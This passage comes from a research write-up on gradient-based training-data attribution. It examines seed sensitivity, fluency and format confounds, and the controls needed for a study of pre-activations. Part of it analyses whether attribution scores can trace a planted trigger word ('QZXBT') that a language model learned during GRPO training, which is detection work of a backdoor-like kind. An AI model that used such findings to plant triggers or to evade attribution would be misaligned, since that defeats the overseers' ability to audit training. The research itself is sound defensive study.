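By step 100, between 82 and 93 percent of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for this model. The average log-probability the model assigned to a response's tokens, which Nautiyal calls fluency, was therefore enough to identify many of the responses. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS.

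Nautiyal then removed the linear effect of fluency and used a cleaner target, the difference between the gradients of two sentences that differed only in the trigger word.

| Score after controlling for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (cosine) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Depending on the seed, one would conclude that only size works, that only direction works, or that both work. Results could also change for the same model. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the seed 1 model, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The error bars didn't account for this kind of change because they covered only the variation within one set of responses.

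The three final models, trained with identical settings, produced "QZXBT" on 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. The experiment has too few sets of responses per model to separate differences between models from luck in sampling.

### A steadier signal in single tokens

The result was more stable when Nautiyal used only the gradient of the trigger word's own tokens. That gradient's cosine with a target built from "QZXBT" in real responses was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on the three seeds, all clearly above zero. With a target that put "QZXBT" at the start of an artificial reply, the cosines were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111, so the result depends heavily on the context used to build the target.

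The likely reason is that "QZXBT" is a small part of a long response, and the gradient of the whole response mixes it with everything else the model wrote. Isolating its tokens removes the rest. Yeh and colleagues also found concentrated influence using embedding scores, which can be split by word. For one pair of online comments, the shared word "lazy" contributed −7.6 of a total score of −9.2.

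This evidence is limited, however. Both sides of the comparison come from the same word, and the model uses the same weights to read a token and to predict it, which may make the gradients more alike. Nautiyal also did not show that token scores could identify the rollouts responsible. The result is still encouraging for pre-activations, because a researcher could score each token's outer product instead of whole texts.

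BehaviorTrace covers only one small model, one training algorithm and a word that a simple text search could find. The explanation for the size effect depends on how GRPO scales rewards, so it may not apply to other kinds of training.

### What cosine similarity leaves in

Removing gradient size doesn't remove every irrelevant similarity. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, scored 30,000 ten-second music clips for their influence on 480 pieces generated by each of four models. They separated out the part of each score that was common to all the pieces. This shared part made up 11 to 40 percent of the variation in dot-product scores, depending on the model, and the figures for cosines were almost exactly the same.

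A clip's shared score was nearly uncorrelated with the length of its gradient, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.15 for these two methods. Instead, the gradients of the generated pieces had a direction in common, and clips aligned with that direction scored well for all of the pieces. This differs from what Hanawa and colleagues found in classifiers, perhaps because music clips of equal length vary less in gradient size.

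The shared part of the scores reflected a real effect, at least partly. For a dot-product method and a more elaborate one, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest shared scores and retrained. The new models assigned lower probability to the generated pieces than models trained without 3,000 random clips did. So those clips affected the generated pieces in general, and they would be a poor explanation of any particular piece.

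Answer format can mislead in a similar way. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. Gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a cosine similarity of about zero. A high cosine similarity between two training examples' gradients may therefore mean only that their answers have the same kind of format, such as a single letter.

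### Controls for a study of pre-activations

A ranking of updates by their dot product with a pre-activation should appear beside a *size-only ranking*. This can rank updates by the size of Δₜ, which ignores the input, or by the length of Δₜf. If ranking by the length of Δₜf gives nearly the same list as the dot product, the direction of the pre-activation has almost no effect on the ranking. This would be a good test of the early updates that dominated one layer of Pfahler and Morik's image network.

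*Random updates* show what scores to expect by chance. A shuffled list gives the baseline for precision, and random matrices of the same size as the real updates show how large a cosine can arise by chance. Neither baseline would reveal a direction shared by all inputs, like the one in the music models. To account for such a direction, the researcher can score the same updates against the pre-activations of unrelated inputs and subtract each update's average score on those inputs. A researcher who removes the top-ranked examples and retrains should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples. Vitel and Chhabra's Llama results show that an attribution method can easily fail to beat random removal.

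Whether a test needs several seeds depends on the claim. The split of one finished network's pre-activation is exact and comes out the same each time it is calculated. A general claim, such as that pictures of cars help form the representation of trucks, has to hold when the network is retrained. Ample evidence from gradient methods shows that this can't be assumed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that scores were very sensitive to the random seed, the order of the data and the batch size. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), the starting weights caused more variation than the composition of the batches. *f-INE* (2025) points out that data that looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next. Averaging scores over independent runs reduces noise from the attribution method, as *Efficient and Accurate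 Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains, but the effects measured by retraining need averaging too.

Finally, the study needs a *planted cause*, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's zeros would be an easy one to start with. One could record every example's outer product while training on the photographs and zeros, then check whether the zeros' contributions rank highest for a new zero at each layer. A complete record would include the first few steps, when the zeros still had large errors, so the low-loss penalty might do less harm than it did to methods that use only the finished network. For a language model, the planted examples should vary in format, or the score may succeed just by matching format.

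Before running such a test, the researcher should calculate the highest precision any score could reach given how the updates were recorded, and confirm by retraining that the planted examples caused the behaviour. If the score then fails, the sum of contributions is still correct, but its largest terms are not a reliable guide to what the network learned from.
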